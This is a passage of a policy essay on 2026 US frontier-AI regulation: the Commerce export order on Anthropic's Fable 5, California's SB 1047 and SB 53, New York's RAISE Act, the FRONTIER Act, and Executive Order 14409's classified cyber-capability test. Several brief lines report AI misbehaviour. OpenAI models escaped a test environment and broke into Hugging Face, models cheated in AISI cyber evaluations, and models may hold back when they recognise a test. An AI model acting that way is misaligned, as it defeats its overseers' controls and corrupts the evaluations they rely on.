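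Almost all the public evidence for the order comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had heard only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

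Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and it conceded that someone would probably find a broader jailbreak eventually. But the government has published nothing that contradicts the company's account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government was responding to a serious new ability or overreacting to an ordinary one.

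### Is using a model an export?

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify a single company privately of a new licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering all foreigners had no precedent.

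Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis was weak in several places. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also applied to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian dentist. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that statute covers the models, Commerce had to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

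For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on "deemed exports". This doctrine treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets a reply, but never sees the weights or the code. The Bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

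Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison seems sound and, if anything, understates the difficulty for Commerce, since a person who receives object code has a working copy of the program, while a chatbot user has no copy of the model. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights directly.

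The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that neither the statute nor the regulations treat cloud use as a release. The withdrawn 2025 rule might not have supported the order either. Its entry 4E091 would have clearly allowed Commerce to stop Anthropic from sending the weights abroad, but the order mostly concerned people who would never have received the weights.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). No court had settled the question by then. Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). S&P Global describes the outcome of the negotiations as a partial reversal, so some conditions may have remained.

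### Notice and evidence

In January 2025 the Bureau gave companies four months to prepare, citing the Export Control Reform Act's requirement that its rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". A developer could have worked out before training began whether its model was likely to need a licence, and critics of the threshold could have objected publicly. In June 2026 Anthropic learned of the requirement after it had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people, by its own count. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

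The 2025 rule, however, would not have addressed the problem that apparently prompted the letter, because a jailbreak changes what users can get out of a model but not the compute used to train it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training, so no compute threshold could distinguish the guarded version from the less guarded one. The government can issue an order based on observed behaviour when a safeguard fails and lift it once the developer has fixed the fault, whereas a model above a compute threshold would have remained controlled even if its safeguards improved.

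That advantage depends on applying the same standard to everyone. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the letter restricted one company for an ability its competitors were also selling. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence settles whether it was, and a published test would have made the suspicion easier to check. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in a statute and based on technical facts.

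The government continued to decide case by case. In late June, at its request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, with officials approving access one by one, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Five Democratic senators then wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to assess models and what it had based the Anthropic order on. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Kessler added that companies now knew the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary review scheme that President Trump had ordered ten days before the letter. Developers therefore have a strong reason to join the scheme, but no public standard for judging whether their next model could prompt a similar letter.

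## California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that applies to general models above 10^26 operations, and a bill in Congress would make that threshold national. The wording of all four derives from a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators kept the threshold from Executive Order 14110 but gradually changed which companies have the heaviest duties once a model exceeds it.

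### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, a model would have been covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations would have counted as a derivative of the original.

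The two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were close together in 2024. Jack Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $69 million, or $104 million with an allowance for failed runs. A model had to meet both conditions, so the amount of computation needed to qualify would have risen as chips improved, even if the law stayed the same. At Clark's lower price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in spring 2024. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, it would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 in spring 2026 and 5.4 × 10^26 two years after that. From 2027 a new state agency could have raised or lowered the compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.

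Neither condition concerned generality or danger. A carmaker's driving model would have been covered if it cost enough to train. The bill addressed danger through the duties it placed on developers, which went beyond the reporting required by Executive Order 14110. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

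The committee's analysis begins with an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warn that people could lose control of autonomous AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction", and it repeats that warning when it recommends the bill. It also describes the models the bill targets as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". This is better evidence of concern about AGI than anything in the federal order, although it shows what the committee's staff wrote and not why each legislator voted for the bill.

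### The veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or for important decisions.

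The first objection is correct about compute, as the small chemistry and biology tools show, but it supports adding rules for small models rather than exempting large ones. The second would suit a law about hiring software, but it fits badly with a law about weapons and loss of control, because a model that can help someone build a weapon has that ability whatever use its developer intended.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts compared thresholds based on the developer, on the cost of a model, on its abilities and on its effects, such as how many people use it. They considered training compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it better to combine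 it with other measures for most purposes. They were sceptical of general thresholds based on the size of the developer. They wanted legislators to be able to change both the measure they chose and its numerical threshold.

### The shared definition

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote this bill too. It kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the $100 million cost condition, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. It mainly requires companies to publish and report what they do about risk.

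SB 53 puts each element of the old definitions in a separate term. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" has trained or begun to train a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

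"Catastrophic risk" is the term that describes the danger. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
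- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion addresses the objection that a chatbot adds no danger when it repeats what a search engine would find.

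New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

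### What the separation achieves

Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use foundation models as dangerous, so someone had to test a model to know whether it belonged in the category. Under SB 53, a company can tell from its training records and accounts whether it is covered, and it can't avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless or has good safeguards. The compute threshold then leads to a capability test that the company writes itself. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about them.

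The separation also removes one of the mismatches in the federal order. A driving model trained on road video with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is not a foundation model, so SB 53 does not cover it. The other mismatch remains. The 70-billion-parameter model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent used 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and its developer has no obligations under SB 53. The California Legislature acknowledged this kind of gap in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need more legislation. The legislature thus accepted Newsom's objection as a prediction but did not change the threshold.

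The statute is less clear about modified models. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the statute counts both the original run and later fine-tuning. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used or intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and neither company did so alone. If the original run counted against anyone who modified the model, a hobbyist who adjusted a large open model on one chip would become a frontier developer. Counting only each company's own computing avoids that result but leaves nobody responsible for the combined model. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuning on this scale only if the original model was already above the threshold.

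SB 53 covers models used only inside a company better than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and its framework must cover models that get around oversight. A laboratory that used its strongest model only to build the next one might fall outside the AI Act, but California's law would still apply if the laboratory's revenue was high enough.

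Whether a developer can be fined also depends on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but not face that penalty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

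The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Without physical injury or enormous damage, such a break-in would be reportable only if the models had deceived their developer to subvert its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The law may therefore not require a report when a model evades control and does ordinary damage, even though it names evading control as a catastrophic danger.

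### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test moves part of the trigger from the model to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, goes much further. It proposes regulating the few large companies that develop the most powerful AI, using a trigger such as $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development.

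They argue in part that compute thresholds are becoming unreliable because developers are finding ways to improve a model without a larger training run. They also argue that much of the danger comes from a company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets, watches for disloyal employees and uses unreleased models in its own research. This conduct cannot be tied to one finished model. A rule about companies can cover it without requiring a regulator to decide when an updated model has become a new one. Such a rule also spares a small company that trains one large model and has no compliance department.

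However, a spending trigger can also miss companies that spend little, since a small company might distil a powerful model or modify an open one at low cost. California's legislators described this future in their finding. Supporters can reply that new dangers will probably appear first at the biggest spenders, so watching them gives everyone else time to prepare. This helps with discovering a danger but does not control it once cheap copies spread.

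Spending is also a worse measure of generality than compute. Some companies spend billions on AI for driving or advertising without building anything close to AGI, and a law would need another definition to exclude them. Cloud providers can estimate a customer's training compute, but only the company's own accounts show how much of its payroll went on AI. This is partly why the California experts were sceptical of developer-based thresholds.

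SB 53 combines the two approaches, using compute to identify the models and revenue to identify the companies that can afford to comply. But revenue is a poor guide to who is building the most advanced systems. A supermarket chain with $30 billion in sales would count as a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model, while a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and worked directly towards superintelligence would not count if it sold nothing.

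### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a broad draft that also covered workforce training and international standards. On 23 July they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), takes its definitions of foundation model and frontier model almost word for word from SB 53, but sorts companies mainly by what they spend.

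| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework, yearly audit of compliance, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

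A company reaches the upper tiers only if it meets both financial tests and has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations. The large tier requires average spending of about $333 million a year, a third of the figure Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

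The following invented companies show how differently the two laws sort developers.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI company with a model above 10^26, $15 billion in yearly revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over three years | Large | Very large |
| Supermarket chain with a model above 10^26, $30 billion in yearly revenue and $200 million in AI spending over three years | Large | Lowest tier |
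| Laboratory with a model above 10^26, no revenue and $5 billion in AI spending over three years | Lighter duties | Lowest tier |
| Start-up with the nerve-agent model at 6.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending test corrects the result for the supermarket, but the laboratory still escapes the heavy duties because the sponsors also kept a revenue condition. The laboratory's $5 billion in AI spending is five times the minimum for the large tier, so it is hard to see what another $50 million in sales would show about the danger of its models.

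The bill may also contain a loophole for company groups. Like SB 53, it adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own. But SB 53 counts companies under direct or indirect control, while the House bill counts only those that control another company, or are controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A parent could then divide its AI spending between itself and a direct subsidiary without the two amounts being combined. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it with a few words.

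Only the highest tier requires an outside judgment of a model's danger. Very large developers must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to assess whether their precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation reports at least every six months. This tier roughly follows Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter before closer testing, but it also depends on how much the developer has spent. A developer that had spent $2 billion could have an equally dangerous model, but an auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework.

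The bill also defines danger slightly differently from California's law. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is not publicly available. For incident reports, it removes the requirement of death or injury, so losing control of a frontier model counts as an incident on its own. Under this wording, a developer whose models broke out of a test and attacked another company would have a much weaker argument for not reporting it.

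### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years.

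Unless an order stated otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. An order could therefore cover a small distilled model whose own training compute fell below the threshold. But the original must be a frontier model, so the Secretary could not use section 8 against the nerve-agent model in the table.

The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors introduced it six weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, and several of its requirements match complaints about that letter. An order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary must send it to Congress within three days. The developer normally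 gets a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues an order.

These protections have limits. The government could still rely on export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a useful model from a foreign military. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the restrictions on Anthropic did, could therefore end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. The company could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run it.

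### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute and money thresholds by regulation but gives no power to lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted. The same section sets a goal that could require lower thresholds as well as higher ones. They should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of better algorithms, better hardware, training costs and inflation.

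As with the EU's threshold, officials have a reason to raise the compute figure as chips get cheaper and to lower it as algorithms improve. Clark's figure of $69 million for 10^26 operations would fall to about $9 million by mid-2030 if chip prices kept improving at the rate above, and Kumar and Manning also forecast many more models above the threshold. An official who wanted to limit the law to a handful of companies would raise the threshold. But a model is no less capable because its developer paid less, so under the bill's stated goal, a better reason to raise it would be evidence that models just above 10^26 are safe, perhaps because defences have improved.

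Suppose the first model able to give serious help with a biological weapon takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, and better algorithms then halve the requirement every year. By 2029 a developer could match it with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $2 million at Clark's prices, adjusted for cheaper chips. To keep covering models with this ability, the Under Secretary would have to cut the threshold to less than a sixth of its original level. Section 3(f) requires the Under Secretary to consider this kind of progress, but the only response it allows is to leave the threshold unchanged.

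An increase might also be permanent. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and testers then found a dangerous model at 2 × 10^26, restoring the old figure by regulation would be a decrease, which the section does not authorise. Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act both let officials move their thresholds in either direction, as SB 1047 would have done.

The restriction lets a start-up plan knowing that an official won't bring it under federal rules by changing a number, and it leaves the decision to regulate smaller companies to Congress. If regulators tend to expand their own authority, a one-way power guards against that. However, both chambers must pass any correction for cheaper dangerous models, and the problem may develop over months.

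The bill might also stop states from filling the gap. Section 9 bars them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets. The transparency and audit provisions refer to "catastrophic risks", which in this bill come only from frontier models, so a state could argue that it may still regulate models below 10^26 in those two areas. The incident provision refers to safety incidents involving any "AI model", so it seems to bar new state reporting duties for smaller models too.

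The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 9 has no expiry date, but it covers fewer subjects and leaves states free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had worried about the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, citing its narrower effect on state law and its auditing rules. Purser still wanted improvements.

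### The bill's prospects and California's review

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action by 9 September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. A bill with sponsors from both parties could survive that change, but the new majority might want different terms on state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation even when the parties agreed on the broad aims.

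By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can propose a higher or lower compute threshold or a different measure, but only the legislature can adopt the change. The Office of Emergency Services must also start publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, which should be the first official account of what developers report.

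The instructions for the review favour keeping a compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets all three criteria well, while a test of dangerous abilities meets them poorly, especially before training. The department must also follow a federal definition where it is consistent with the law's purposes, so the FRONTIER Act could preserve the 10^26 figure in California even if the Act's limits on state law failed.

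The department's goal also differs from the federal bill's. SB 53 requires it to keep "frontier model" at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which means raising the threshold as the largest models grow. An older model that could still help someone make a weapon might then fall outside the law. The House bill's goal of addressing catastrophic risk is better suited to such a model, but the bill gives its regulator no way to extend the law to cheaper models that pose the same risk.

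## Executive Order 14409: a classified cyber test in place of a compute count

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order drops the 10^26 compute threshold that California, New York and Illinois kept. It creates the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. Both the test and the threshold are classified, and developers take part voluntarily.

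### Claude Mythos Preview

The order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for the model that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

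These challenges test single skills, whereas a real attack combines many steps. The Institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

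The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. That capability was still new, and it worried a government whose hospitals, banks and utilities often run such systems.

The order does not name Mythos Preview, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from a left-leaning think tank, says the model triggered it. A legal briefing on Mondaq also attributes the policy change to new frontier models. The timing and the order's contents support both accounts. A compute threshold would have been little help in April because developers had been passing 10^26 operations since early 2025, so that figure could not have singled out the model that worried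 officials.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. The work is shared by the Treasury, the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

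They must first develop and maintain a classified way of measuring what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The order sets no minimum size and does not require the model to be general. It lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but most commentators take it to also cover the decision about each model, which the order assigns to no one else.

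The officials must also work with developers to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Finally, it can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

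The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might wait until well after 1 March. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer who ignored the section would break no rule in it.

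The administration treats a model's skill at breaking into systems as a danger, but also as a reason to get the model to defenders quickly, which the 2023 order did not attempt. Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

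The administration's stated reasons fit this design. Section 1 credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation", but also says that advanced AI introduces new national security considerations that agencies must handle together. A voluntary scheme lets the government see strong models early without asking Congress for a new power or giving up its objection to licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

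### What a cyber test can detect

Nobody outside the government and a few companies can examine the NSA's benchmark, so the British tests are the best public guide to what such a test might measure. By December the AI Security Institute had built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models captured the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in June, never captured it.

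| Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row, because a model that succeeded 70% of the time would manage that only about once in 70 tries.

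The Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore does not show whether an ordinary customer could break into a real company with the public version. Testing without safeguards is still the right choice for a regulator that wants to know what the underlying model can do, since a thief or a clever user may get past them.

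A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a similar jump when it tested whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A capability test can detect this kind of difference, but a single compute threshold does not rank the models above it.

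### Why the result depends on the tester

A cyber score is less stable than a count of operations. Suppose the NSA had set its threshold at five captures of The Last Ones in ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview made three captures and would have fallen short. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* records that the later version made six and also beat an industrial network that no earlier model had captured. The later version would have met the threshold, so the developer would have had a covered frontier model and an uncovered one under the same name. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since two sets of ten attempts by a model with a steady 45% success rate would differ by three or more captures about a quarter of the time.

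The score also depends on how much computation the model may use during the test. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. Raising the limit changes which tasks an agent can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing, according to a summary in the Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. So a capability threshold still needs a compute figure, but for the test instead of the training run. If officials set that figure too low, they will clear a model that a patient attacker with a bigger budget could use for attacks.

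Models can distort test results in other ways. The same updates report that the Institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while recognising the test and holding back would make it look less capable.

The order's instruction to "maintain" the benchmark may be harder to carry out than the instruction to develop it, because models are improving so quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the Institute tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can finish reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold, and the newest models then beat that trend as well. The Institute had already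 warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it needed Zero Energy within the year.

### GPT-5.6: a restriction before the test was due

On 25 June, more than a month before the government's deadline for its benchmark, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI for security reasons to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

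OpenAI complied the next day with a preview for about 20 companies, the number reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company said it was accepting a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

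OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. The model found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. It fell short of the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber danger. OpenAI disliked the government's procedure but shared some of its caution. The company said benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

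The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began. No one has published the standard that the model failed in June or met in July, and there may not have been one.

### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia.

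The public details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses risks to national security. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies conduct the review and want models close to launch instead of early versions. During the 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and even their own employees get limited access.

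It is unclear whether a model must meet both this description and the NSA's threshold, or whether the description only paraphrases the classified test in broad terms for people without clearance. The difference matters because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber test cannot cover.

The limit on employees is also relevant to a gap in many AI rules, which don't cover a company's internal use of unreleased models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for that summer's break-ins. But the review period is counted back from a planned release date, and a developer that kept its strongest model for its own research would have no such date.

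### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, although the order does not. Axios reports an explicit statement that the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering an extension.

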